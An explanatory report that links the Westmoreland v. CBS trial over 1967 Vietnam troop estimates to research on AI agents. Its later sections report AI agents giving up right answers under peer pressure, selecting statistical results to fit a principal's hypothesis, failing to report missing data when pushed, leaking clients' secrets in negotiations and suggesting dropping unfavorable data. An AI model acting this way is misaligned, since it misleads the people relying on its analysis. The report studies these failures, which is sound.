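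For the defense, Adams called the affair the biggest scandal in military intelligence that he knew of. Allen testified that the self-defense forces belonged in the count and had caused as much as 40 percent of American losses. Adams put the irregulars' share at a third. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, a public television program that summarized the testimony on the day of the settlement, reported that Allen also repeated his "mistake of the century" remark.

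Boies then played the broadcast, stopping the tape dozens of times so that Crile could defend each point. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CBS Westmoreland Story Substantiated, Producer Says*, Boies challenged the other side to name the statements it thought were false. Burt declined and instead asked Crile whether Tet had been an American victory. The challenge was partly for show, because Westmoreland had always denied the central charge, but it drew attention to how much of the plaintiff's case concerned Crile's conduct.

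McChristian and Hawkins hurt Westmoreland's case most. Adams and Crile were defendants and Allen was a civilian, but McChristian had run MACV's intelligence staff and Hawkins its order-of-battle branch. McChristian described the "bombshell" conversation about his cable, and Hawkins admitted ordering cuts that he knew were unsupported by evidence. Hawkins also said he believed the orders had originated with Westmoreland, but this is weaker evidence than his account of his own actions, because he had received his orders from Davidson and Morris.

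### The settlement

Westmoreland dropped the suit on 18 February 1985, days before the jury would have received the case and the day before Wallace was due to testify. In a joint statement, CBS said that it respected Westmoreland's long service and "never intended to assert and does not believe" that he was unpatriotic or disloyal "in performing his duties as he saw them". The network paid no damages, made no apology and gave him no air time to reply. It remained free to show the program again, and each side paid its own costs.

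"I consider that I've won," Westmoreland told reporters. He said the joint statement would have satisfied him at any point since the broadcast. Sauter said the trial had vindicated the program. On the *NewsHour* that evening, Robert MacNeil asked Burt how the statement could have restored the general's honor if CBS still stood by the documentary. Burt replied that he did not think the two positions could be reconciled.

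Boies had told the jury in his opening statement that Westmoreland might well have misled people because he believed it served his country. On that view, an officer can be patriotic and still send his superiors a false number, so CBS could praise Westmoreland's loyalty without withdrawing anything it had said about the count. Boies was right about the wording, since the passage that Westmoreland read to reporters did not mention enemy strength.

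Burt denied that McChristian's and Hawkins's testimony had forced his client to give up, but the timing and the jurors' opinions suggest otherwise. Eleven jurors spoke to reporters after Leval dismissed them, and the Los Angeles Times' *Some Tell Admiration for General* found that most had been favoring CBS. Juror Patricia Roth, an art teacher, had concluded that the program was true. The foreman was also leaning toward the network, and another juror shook Adams's hand and called him a hero.

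Only one juror, an accountant named Michael Sussman, had leaned toward Westmoreland. He thought CBS had shown reckless disregard for the truth by interviewing too few people on the general's side, an argument close to the one Leval had considered probably insufficient. Two others were undecided. One of them, Eileen Miller, believed CBS had been sincere, so she was ready to decide the legal question even though she had not made up her mind whether the network's charges were true. None of these opinions amounts to a verdict, because the jurors had not yet heard closing arguments or deliberated.

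Leval told them that it might be "for the best that the verdict be left to history". He thought the issues were too subtle for a finding in favor of one side, and that the trial might be most valuable for the record it created.

### The trial record as evidence

No court decided whether Westmoreland had imposed a ceiling or whether CBS had libeled him. But the trial made some claims much harder to defend, such as Graham's statement to CBS that Adams was the only analyst in American intelligence who differed significantly from the command's numbers. By the end of the trial, MACV's former intelligence chief and its head of order of battle had said publicly and under oath that they had differed too.

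The witnesses were describing events from more than seventeen years before, and some accounts became firmer with time. In the broadcast, McChristian described only a "definite impression" that Westmoreland feared a political bombshell, but in court he quoted Westmoreland as saying so. He may have been holding back on camera, as he claimed, or he may have come to remember an impression as a quotation. Both versions support the claim that Westmoreland worried about the political effect, but his exact words are less certain.

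Almost everyone involved had something to protect. Westmoreland was defending his reputation, and Carver and Helms were defending the bargain they had made. Helms gave Westmoreland's side a sworn statement, and CBS complained that it could not test the statement against the missing records. Adams had staked his career on the charge and was a defendant. McChristian was vouching for his own estimates against the officers who had replaced those estimates.

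Hawkins's testimony is more believable because he was confessing to his own misconduct, which people seldom invent. But he admired Adams, whom he called the conscience of every intelligence officer, and he told McGrory, in *One Tunnel Finally Ends* (1985), that holding down the count had meant almost six more years of war and nearly 20,000 more deaths. That belief gave him a strong reason to see an order from the top where there may have been only pressure. He was still facing cross-examination when the case ended, though McGrory, who was plainly on his side, thought Burt had failed to find any contradiction in his story.

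Letters and cables from the time do not depend on later recollection. Meacham wrote to his wife from Saigon that he had never assembled "such a pack of truly gargantuan falsehoods", and that "Someday, it may come out about how we lied about these figures." Yet when Crile interviewed him for the program, Meacham insisted that he had no sense of having falsified intelligence, and that it was "not a question of honesty or dishonesty". The letters deserve more weight because he wrote them in private, with no lawsuit in view, while in the interview a television producer was pressing him to confess. A tired officer may exaggerate to his wife, and the quoted lines do not identify who ordered the falsehoods, but they are still hard to reconcile with the claim that MACV's staff believed its own figures.

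Documents can mislead as well. Abrams's cable shows what worried the command, but not what Abrams thought the true total was. The lawyers also shaped the collection by asking for papers that might help them win rather than for a balanced history of the count. The collection had gaps too, and CBS said it had learned that the CIA had destroyed or misplaced some of the notes and minutes the network wanted.

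The Inspector General's 1968 report is the most frustrating omission. His staff gathered its information that summer, less than a year after the Saigon conference, when the participants' memories were fresh and there was no lawsuit. The informants were not under oath, and most were probably CIA employees talking about their own superiors. But they spoke in confidence, and neither Westmoreland's lawyers nor CBS's ever got to read what they said.

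## Whether AI analysts give way to their peers: the experiments

Historians cannot find out what each CIA analyst would have written alone in the autumn of 1967, but researchers can come close to doing this with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. They ask the model a question, ask it again after showing it other answers, and compare the two replies. Most of these researchers want to know whether a group of models answers better than one, but their results also show how often a model gives up a right answer when others disagree.

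In this research, an agent is a model with a role in a shared task, and several agents may be copies of one model. "Gives in" and "holds" describe only what an agent writes.

### How a debate runs

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, ran a typical version with three agents, built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

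1. In round 0 each agent answered alone and gave its reasoning.
2. In round 1 each agent read what the other two had written, answered again, and stated whether it had changed its position and why.
3. Round 2 repeated this with the answers from round 1.
4. A program counted the final answers, and the majority's answer became the group's.

A live debate is hard to interpret because every agent's answer affects the others. Many experimenters therefore script the peers' responses and test one agent at a time. They borrowed the idea from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in 1951 asked people for a judgment after the rest of the group had given the same wrong one. Asch's subjects gave the group's answer on about 32 percent of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which adapts his experiment to models.

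### The share of right answers abandoned

The usual measure of conformity is how often an agent switches to its peers' wrong answer on questions it answered correctly alone. If it gets 200 questions right alone and then switches on 50 of them, its conformity rate is 25 percent.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured this rate in 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used three sets of questions: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; GPQA, which has harder science questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. The table gives the average percentage of right answers that the models changed to the peers' answer.

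| What the agent saw | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| A wrong majority and one right peer | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong peers, answers only | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong peers who sounded certain | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong peers who gave a short reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

The agents gave way noticeably less often when one peer gave the right answer, as Asch's subjects did when they had a fellow dissenter. Peers who sounded certain persuaded the agents less than peers who simply gave an answer.

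Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, which an agent has little reason to defend. Hussain and Nielbo calculated that guesses could make up to 57 percent of the right answers on GPQA. They therefore looked separately at right answers that a model had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7 percent of these on MMLU and 34.4 percent on GPQA.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, the steadiest gave up 1.8 percent of its right answers and the least steady 83.7 percent. A model's size did not predict how often it gave in, but on the two multiple-choice tests more accurate models gave in less often. On SimpleQA, the models gave up 77.5 percent of their right answers when the answer was a number and 59.8 percent when it was a person's name. Hussain and Nielbo concluded that conformity is highest where a model has no way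 to check its answer. An estimate of enemy strength is also a number that nobody can derive by logic, though an analyst with captured documents has more to check it against than a model answering from memory.

### When an agent should change its answer

An agent that has made a mistake should change its answer when a peer points the mistake out. In this report, conformity means changing an answer because peers hold a different one, not because of their reasons. An experimenter who counts every change as conformity will overstate it, because some changes are responses to the peers' reasons and others have nothing to do with the peers.

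*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by adding a control. Five agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 4,900 questions from a harder version of MMLU. They disagreed on about a thousand, and each agent then answered those again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing its peers' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

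The agents changed 37 percent of their answers when they reconsidered alone and 47 percent when they saw their peers' answers, so most of the changes would probably have happened anyway. Hao and colleagues counted a change as conformity only if the agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone and then switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. That happened in 960 of 3,277 cases, or 29 percent. Chance probably accounts for some of these, because GPT-4o can give different answers to the same question.

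Even under this stricter definition, the changes helped slightly more often than they hurt. The agent replaced a wrong answer with the right one in 349 cases, a right answer with a wrong one in 295, and one wrong answer with another in 316.

Agents were much more likely to give up a correct answer when no peer agreed with them. Of the agents that were right and had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 6 percent switched to a wrong answer when three of their four peers agreed with them, compared with 68 percent when none did. Unlike the peers in Asch's experiments, these peers did not necessarily agree with one another. When agents could also read their peers' reasoning, the figure for those with no support rose to 96 percent, though that is based on only 98 cases.

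That last result suggests that we should not rely on reasons to solve the problem. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues gave agents a wrong answer from a single peer, either alone or with a plausible false explanation written for that question. With the explanation, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 87 percent of the time, up from 64 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer Chinese model, did so 37 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. The researchers had chosen questions on which GPT-4o was easy to mislead, so the rates are too high for ordinary debates, but the increase shows that a bad argument can persuade an agent. An agent misled this way has made an error without conforming, but someone reading only the final answers could not tell whether it had been persuaded or had conformed.

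Instructing agents to stand firm can help them keep right answers, but it also makes them less likely to accept good corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested five instructions that asked for an immediate answer, and each one that significantly helped agents keep right answers also made them less likely to accept right answers from their peers. On MMLU, the best instruction from earlier research, called Reflection, raised the rate at which agents kept right answers by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the rate at which they accepted corrections by 15.3 points.

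Asking the agent to work through the problem before answering did better than the other instructions. On the MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer, it improved both measures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points. On GPQA and SimpleQA it had the same drawback as the others. An agent can't tell a good correction from a bad one without some independent way to check the answer.

### What remains of the abandoned answer

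An agent that repeats the majority's answer may still be processing the question in the way that led to its own answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for signs of this inside four open-weight models. They used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The model has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid, but nobody in the conversation writes "Spain". Ni and Zou call this unstated middle step the bridge.

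Ni and Zou first had the agent answer alone and kept only the questions it got right. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Just as it began its second answer, Ni and Zou checked whether they could still find Spain in the model's internal state.

A language model processes text in layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. A "lens" converts the list at one layer into a ranking of words, roughly those the model is on its way to producing. Ni and Zou mainly used the Jacobian lens, which accounts for the average effect of the later layers. They recorded a hit if the bridge ranked in the top 100 of a vocabulary of at least 128,000 entries, then subtracted the hit rate for an unrelated place that nobody had mentioned. A score of 0 means the bridge appeared no more often than the unrelated place, and the maximum is 1.

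In a follow-up, they replaced the agent's first answer in the transcript with "(answer submitted)", so the agent could no longer see what it had written. The bridge scores in the table are for agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score, visible | Bridge score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
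| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

With the first answer visible, three of the four models showed a clear trace of the bridge while stating the majority's answer. With it hidden, all four did. (Capitals make the simplest example, but in three of the models no agent gave in on one. Their agents gave in on questions about people's birthplaces and universities.)

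When its first answer was hidden, the smallest Qwen model gave in to its peers on 89 percent of the questions, up from 8 percent. Its apparent steadiness had depended on seeing its own earlier answer. Llama gave in less often when its first answer was hidden, so there is no general rule, but a developer who leaves agents' earlier answers out of the transcript could produce far more agreement without changing the model or the peers' arguments.

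The bridge scores are weaker evidence about what the agents believed. Ni and Zou write that the trace does not show belief, and their other results support this. Agents that had never given a first answer also showed the bridge, so a model may compute it from the question regardless of the answer it is about to give. Agents that gave in also showed traces of the bridge behind the peers' wrong answer. A missing trace does not prove that an agent was persuaded, either. When a coordinator told the agents what to state, the trace nearly vanished in three of the models, although nobody had given them a reason to change their minds.

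Ni and Zou also pushed the model's internal state toward the original bridge. In agents that had given in, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41 percent of trials with the small Qwen model and 19 percent with the larger one. Pushing toward an unrelated place did so in 8 and 9 percent. This suggests that the Qwen models could still use the bridge. But the push had no effect in Gemma or Llama, and Ni and Zou chose the strength that worked best after seeing the results.

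Ni and Zou also could not get better answers by counting internal traces as votes. In live debates among three copies of a model, the stated answers after round 1 were at least as accurate as the answers the lens ranked highest, for example 76 against 71 percent in the small Qwen model. An earlier attempt to read multiple-choice letters inside the models failed. Ni and Zou told agents which letter to report, and at the layer they had chosen, the lens ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases.

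### One right agent among five

Debate can produce agreement while losing information. Suppose, for example, that on each of 100 GPQA questions, one of five agents starts with the right answer and the other four share the same wrong one. Suppose also that the four never change their answer, and that the lone agent gives in 54.8 percent of the time, Hussain and Nielbo's average rate for four wrong peers.

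In round 1, the lone agent gives in on about 55 questions and keeps its answer on 45. If the same rate applies in round 2, it gives in on another 25 and keeps its answer on 20. That is probably too pessimistic, because an answer that survives one round is likely to be firmer. At the 34.4 percent rate for firmer answers, the agent gives in on about 15 more and keeps its answer on 30.

| Stage | Debates with a right dissenter | Debates that look unanimous |
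|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 100 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 45 | 55 |
| After round 2, same rate | 20 | 80 |
| After round 2, lower rate | 30 | 70 |

The majority was wrong on all 100 questions at the start, so the group's score does not get worse, but the reader loses the warning that disagreement gave. Suppose the agents also answer 300 questions on which all five start out right and stay right. In round 0, every unanimous answer is correct. After two rounds, 370 to 380 answers are unanimous, and 70 to 80 of those, about one in five, are wrong. Someone who reads only the final answers cannot tell which ones.

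Real debates are less one-sided, because the lone agent sometimes persuades the others. Hao and colleagues tested how often by showing agents that had started out wrong a constructed set of four peer answers. When none of the four was right, 5.6 percent of the agents ended up right. That rose to 14 percent with one right answer and 61 percent with two, so a lone dissenter has some influence, but much less than a pair.

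The loss is also easy to prevent, because the program already has every agent's round 0 answer and can print those answers beside the final one.

### Right minorities and better answers

Dissent often survives a debate. In He and colleagues' experiment, the three agents were still split two to one after both rounds on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these, about a quarter. This result may overstate how often dissent survives elsewhere, because the researchers had instructed one of the agents to resist conformity.

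He and colleagues could not make much use of these minorities. Always taking the minority's side would have lowered overall accuracy by 19 percentage points, because the majority was usually right. They then asked GPT-4o to read the debates and decide when to overrule the majority. It did so correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times.

A small statistical program did better, using features such as how much support each side's reasoning received. It overruled the majority correctly 39 times and wrongly 9 times, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points out of a possible 10. That gain may be overstated, because He and colleagues set the program's thresholds on the same questions they used to score it. The minority's answer is worth recording, but a reader still has to examine the evidence to know whether to believe it.

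Debate can also improve answers. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave teams of agents logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents proposed a full solution, then discussed the characters one at a time and could revise after each discussion. The share of puzzles that the teams solved completely rose from 17 to 69 percent with four characters and from 3 to 36 percent with eight.

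These gains are much larger than any in Hao and colleagues' study, where agents that debated and agents that reconsidered alone reached the same majority-vote accuracy, 77.35 percent, and debate used 57 percent more text. One reason may be that an agent can check a claim about a knight or a knave against the other statements, and Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning helps in that situation. Another may be that Wu and colleagues compared the teams before and after debate, not with agents that had reconsidered each character alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time on the problem.

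In the puzzles, agents that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves in only 3.6 to 34.4 percent of cases, and the stronger models did so more often. A later paper by He and colleagues cited the 3.6 percent as a sign that agents abandon correct judgments, but those agents were wrong from the start. Wu and colleagues also found that agents that began in a correct minority kept their answer more readily than agents in a wrong minority corrected theirs.

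### Estimates, forecasts and investigations

The work of intelligence analysts is closer to estimating a quantity, forecasting an event or finding the cause of a failure than to choosing among four options, which they seldom do. Experiments on estimation, forecasting and diagnosis give sharply different results.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) showed photographs of a jar holding between 38 and 589 plastic disks to three small models from different companies. Each model first estimated the number alone. The three then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds, with instructions to try to reach a consensus. Afterwards, each gave a new individual estimate.

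The consensus was more accurate than the average of the three starting estimates. Typical errors fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. The models then gave their own estimates and were free to return to their first numbers. These later estimates were about as good as the consensus, so the models had not agreed merely to produce a joint answer. Showing the models one another's numbers without discussion helped less.

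Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found similar improvements when the models judged scientific papers and looked for sabotage in records of another agent's work. They also saw an improvement in the models' forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup, made before each round, though there were only 44 results to predict. But discussion brought no benefit when all the members of a group were copies of one model. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they have less to correct in one another.

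*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where sharing opinions made a group of AI agents much less accurate. The researchers planted a fault in a simulated trading firm of twelve agents and asked the agents to identify its source. Each agent wrote an assessment and then voted in private. With the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the group found the source in 85 percent of cases when the agents voted without seeing the others' assessments, but in only 36 percent when they read all the assessments first. Unanimous votes rose from none to 55 percent of cases.

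The cause was a harmless oddity in one data feed, which was reporting financial results from the future. Most of the assessments mentioned it. An agent working alone usually named the real culprit. After reading that its peers had all noticed the feed, the agent also listed the Fundamentals Analyst, which was connected with the feed, as a suspect. The real culprit was often still on the list, but the Fundamentals Analyst now had as many votes, and the group blamed it instead. Secret voting didn't prevent this because the agents had already read the same assessments. Letting them question one another before voting raised the group's accuracy to 67 percent, still well below its accuracy with independent votes.

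This was an extreme case. In two other settings without such a distraction, sharing assessments had little effect on accuracy. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that sharing increased unanimity in all nine combinations of model and task, whether or not the answers improved. Each of their groups also consisted of copies of a single model, which may explain part of the difference from the jar experiment.

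None of these experiments tested the most capable models of late 2026. Ni and Zou used Claude Opus 5.5 to help write and run their code, but the largest model they tested has 27 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. Hussain and Nielbo's largest has 70 billion, and Hao and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, from 2024. Stronger models may well give in less, since more knowledgeable models kept their answers more often on the quizzes and stronger ones abandoned wrong majorities more often in the puzzles. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the most accurate of the three models at finding the fault in the trading firm when its agents voted independently, lost as much accuracy as any of them when its agents shared their assessments.

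The experimenters could count right and wrong answers only because they already knew the correct ones, or soon would. In 1967 nobody had a correct count of the Viet Cong militia to check estimates against. The agents also had no career, superior or public reputation to protect. Those that estimated the disks in the jar came closest to the position of Carver's delegation, because they were told to try to reach a consensus. But nobody on the other side had orders to keep the number down.

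## Whether AI analysts could be bargained into a false consensus

The false consensus of September 1967 came about mainly because the military command had fixed its answer in advance, the CIA's Director cared more about agreement than about any particular figure, the total left out the militia, and a warning about that omission never reached the estimate's conclusions. Peer pressure explains only a small part of it, since the CIA's analysts did not change their minds about the enemy and nobody outvoted them. Researchers have tested AI agents in similar situations, mostly in social science and business.

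The CIA has disclosed little about its use of AI in drafting. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expected "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds that these tools should help analysts draft assessments and verify findings, while humans keep making the important decisions. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach. Neither account of Ellis's remarks mentions AI agents negotiating an estimate with another agency.

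### A principal who fixes the answer

A principal is the person or organization an agent acts for. Colonel Hawkins's principal was MACV, and he defended its limit of 300,000 even though he told George Allen he thought the true number was 500,000.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, created a similar split in two AI agents that write and run their own statistical analyses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, then gave a verdict. The researchers ran each agent 20 times under each of three instructions.

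| Instruction | Claude Code: "supported" | Codex: "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| "You believe the hypothesis" (paraphrased) | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Try defensible methods and select the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts reversed, but its estimates hardly moved. The share of estimates that significantly favored the hypothesis rose from 19 to 26 percent, which could be chance. Claude Code changed how it drew a verdict from the estimates. Under neutral instructions, half of its conclusions cited a rule it had written down beforehand, such as requiring four of six results to be significant. When it had to select supporting results, only two of 20 conclusions cited such a rule.

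MACV's specialists likewise estimated the militia's size in their working papers, while the command's delegation gave no number. But Codex barely responded to the same instruction, so this kind of obedience varies between AI agents.

A principal may not need to give an order to sway an agent's analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a short statement of belief and told them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On the immigration question, the gap between agents with opposite beliefs was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposite views. The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round, but the gap grew as they chose which models to try next, and again when they chose which result to report.

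Alizadeh and colleagues found little effect from a stated belief on the same question. One possible reason for the difference is that Miao and colleagues' agents had to pick a single result from 100, which left more room for selection.

Someone who read only the finished reports would have had trouble spotting the bias. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of Miao and colleagues' reports, and it passed reports on both sides at about the same rate. In a smaller sample, 78 percent of the reports got a pass from at least two of the three human experts on their panel.

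A well-written argument does not show what an agent would have concluded on its own. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first found the side that each of four models consistently took on 145 questions with no agreed answer. They then told each model that the judge leaned the other way and let it choose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side. The models persuaded more often when they argued for their original position, but an AI evaluator rated their arguments against that position as better written. A policymaker could learn very little from a polished defense of the 300,000 figure about what the analyst would have written without instructions.

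### A mandate to reach agreement

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated client. The client set a limit that the agent must never pass and a range of offers that needed the client's permission. The other party followed a fixed script. Liu counted a negotiation as faithful only if the agent made an acceptable deal when one was possible, walked away when none was, and kept the client's secrets. The best model met this standard in 75 percent of 1,435 cases and the worst in 6 percent, while a simple rule-following program met it in 92 percent.

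The models reached 13,755 agreements, 48 percent of which breached at least one duty to the client. Most models rarely accepted a deal beyond the client's limit, but they often told the other party what it was.

Two of the scripted tactics resemble MACV's. One was to claim that a law or policy capped the offer, and the models did about as well against this as against a cooperative opponent. The other was to stonewall, which lowered the rate of faithful outcomes by 9 percentage points. When an institution stonewalled, the models appealed to a higher level in only 56 percent of cases, although they always could. Carver also faced stonewalling and appealed to a higher level, but the person he appealed to was Westmoreland, who he believed had set the limit.

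Carver would have passed Liu's test, because he reached a deal, asked Helms to approve it, and followed instructions that set no minimum. He was a loyal agent, yet the deal misled the people who read the estimate. Liu's main score covers duties to the client, so it would not detect this harm. More loyal AI negotiators would protect a principal who wants an accurate estimate, but they would also help one who wants agreement regardless of accuracy.

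Helms's mandate also lacked a point at which no agreement would be better than a bad one. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI agents bargaining over prices, and in some cases the seller's lowest price was above the buyer's highest, so any deal was a mistake. It scored these cases separately because the share of negotiations that end in a deal cannot show whether an agent walks away when it should.

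Pressure for a particular result can also make an AI agent less likely to report failure. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents on studies whose data or code were unavailable, so the correct response was to report the problem. Claude Code did so every time under ordinary instructions, but only 70 percent of the time when the prompt pushed it to confirm the published result. Codex's rate fell from 90 to 60 percent. An AI negotiator that reports "we could not agree" is giving a similarly unwelcome answer, though the experiment did not involve negotiation.

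An AI agent that refuses to concede a point during negotiations may still concede it in writing. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, call this failure "authoring", in which the agent keeps a secret in conversation and then writes the concession into an email or other document. Anyone supervising AI agents on a joint estimate would therefore need to check each draft as well as the negotiations.

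### Dropping the disputed category

Companies often test a change by showing two versions of a product to different customers. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI analyst that helped employees run these tests. The employees wanted positive results, and in several sessions the analyst suggested ways to get them, such as removing unfavorable days. One employee asked it to look for valid reasons to leave out a date.

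MACV had respectable reasons for leaving out the militia once the figure became awkward. An AI analyst could supply similar reasons in seconds for any category its principal wanted to remove.

The effect on a joint estimate depends on the drafting rule. Suppose agency A estimates enemy strength at 500,000, with 300,000 troops and 200,000 part-time militia. Agency B accepts the troop figure but has orders not to sign any text with a total above 300,000. (In 1967 the agencies also disagreed about the number of troops.) An AI system then writes the summary under one of three rules.

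| Drafting rule | Summary | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Split the difference | "The enemy has about 400,000 people." | A total that neither agency believes, with no sign of a dispute |
| Drop the disputed category | "The enemy's military force is about 300,000." | The number of troops, but nothing about the militia |
| Print both with reasons | "A estimates 500,000 and B 300,000. Both count 300,000 troops. A adds 200,000 militia, whom B does not consider a military threat." | The number of troops, A's figure for the militia, and why the totals differ |

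Splitting the difference treats B's ceiling as evidence. If B's commander lowered it to 200,000, the joint figure would fall from 400,000 to 350,000, even though the enemy's strength had not changed. Agency A would then have a reason to exaggerate its own estimate. Under its orders, B could not sign either joint figure anyway.

Dropping the militia gives B exactly the total it can accept. Every word of the summary is true, but the reader cannot recover the 500,000 figure from it. A system told to find wording that everyone would sign would choose this rule, because it is the only one of the three that B's orders allow.

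Printing both totals gives the reader the most information, but someone must have the authority to publish them over B's objection. Even then, B could give its military argument for excluding the militia without disclosing that its officers were under orders to stay below the ceiling.

### Caveats that do not reach the summary

An AI system that summarized SNIE 14.3-67 could easily leave out the warning in paragraph 37 that the whole Communist organization was much larger than the "Military Force".

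*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that models often stated scientific findings more broadly than the original papers did. Asking for a faithful summary made the problem worse. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models, however, did not differ significantly from the originals.

The wording of a caveat may also affect whether it survives summarizing. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese videos with shortened versions. Shortening tended to remove conversational expressions of doubt and largely kept formal ones, though the effect depended on the set-up. By analogy, a summary of the 1967 estimate might keep the formal words "at least" before 223,000–248,000 but drop the sentence about the larger organization, leaving out around 200,000 people while still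 being accurate.

A caveat is more likely to be lost when an estimate is summarized repeatedly. If we assume that each summary has an 80 percent chance of keeping the caveat, the chance that it survives three in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. An official might well be three summaries removed from the full estimate, reading a briefing based on a summary of its conclusions. The caveat would probably be more likely to survive if it had a figure of its own and appeared in the same sentence as the number it qualifies.

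### An analyst with no career to protect

An AI analyst could be harder to wear down than a human one. Hawkins gave up after several conversations with his superiors, and Adams's long protest ended his career at the CIA. An AI agent has no promotion to lose and would not tire over seven months of meetings. It can attach the same objection and evidence to every draft with almost no effort.

But fear for his career does not explain Carver's bargain very well, because he had unusual access to senior officials and later defended the deal on its merits. Claude Code had no career to protect, and it still gave the verdict its instructions favored in 18 of 20 runs.

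An operator also has more control over an AI analyst than Westmoreland had over his staff. He can change its instructions, replace it with another model, or run it again until he likes the answer. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in one run out of ten. If each new run has the same chance, the probability of getting at least one supporting verdict in 20 runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Miao and colleagues' analyses cost about $1.68 each and took roughly 15 minutes, so 20 runs would cost about $34. The operator could then submit the run he wanted and delete the others, whereas MACV's officers remembered their orders and testified about them seventeen years later.

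A complete record of the runs would make this much harder to hide. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had an AI auditor read the full transcripts of nearly 5,000 analyses, including the code and intermediate results. The auditor rejected 57 percent of runs whose instructions most strongly encouraged a search for support, compared with 23 percent of neutral runs. The instructions still shifted the results among the runs that passed, so the auditor did not catch everything. But it could see far more than the reviewers who read only Miao and colleagues' finished reports.

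Because AI agents are easy to rerun, reviewers can also use reruns to check a suspicious figure. Miao and colleagues propose running many agents on the same question and measuring the share that produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one, which they call the m-value. If three of 100 neutral runs put the enemy at 300,000 or fewer, a reported 300,000 would have an m-value of 0.03, and the reviewer would have good reason to ask how the analyst arrived at it. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a related method that replays agents to correct for selective reporting, arguing that an agent's own caution about cherry-picking cannot provide a statistical guarantee.

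Rerunning an AI analyst cannot expose an error that every run shares. He and colleagues argue that even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes because they learn from similar text. If 100 copies of an AI analyst had all started from the South Vietnamese figure of 112,760 irregulars, as MACV did, they might have agreed on a total near 300,000 without any pressure. Each copy would have reported its actual estimate, but a policymaker might have mistaken their agreement for 100 independent confirmations.

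### Which remedies would have changed the 1967 text

Recording every analyst's estimate before discussion begins, as is commonly proposed, would have changed nothing by itself in 1967. Everyone in the negotiations could already look up the CIA's higher figures from May and June, but no rule required the drafters to include them in the estimate.

The timing of the record also matters. A record made just before the Saigon conference would have shown the command's position but not the much higher total that MACV's own intelligence chief had been ready to report in May. An operator using AI analysts would have to record their answer before telling them what the principal wants. Alizadeh and colleagues could see how far Claude Code's verdicts had shifted only because they also had neutral runs.

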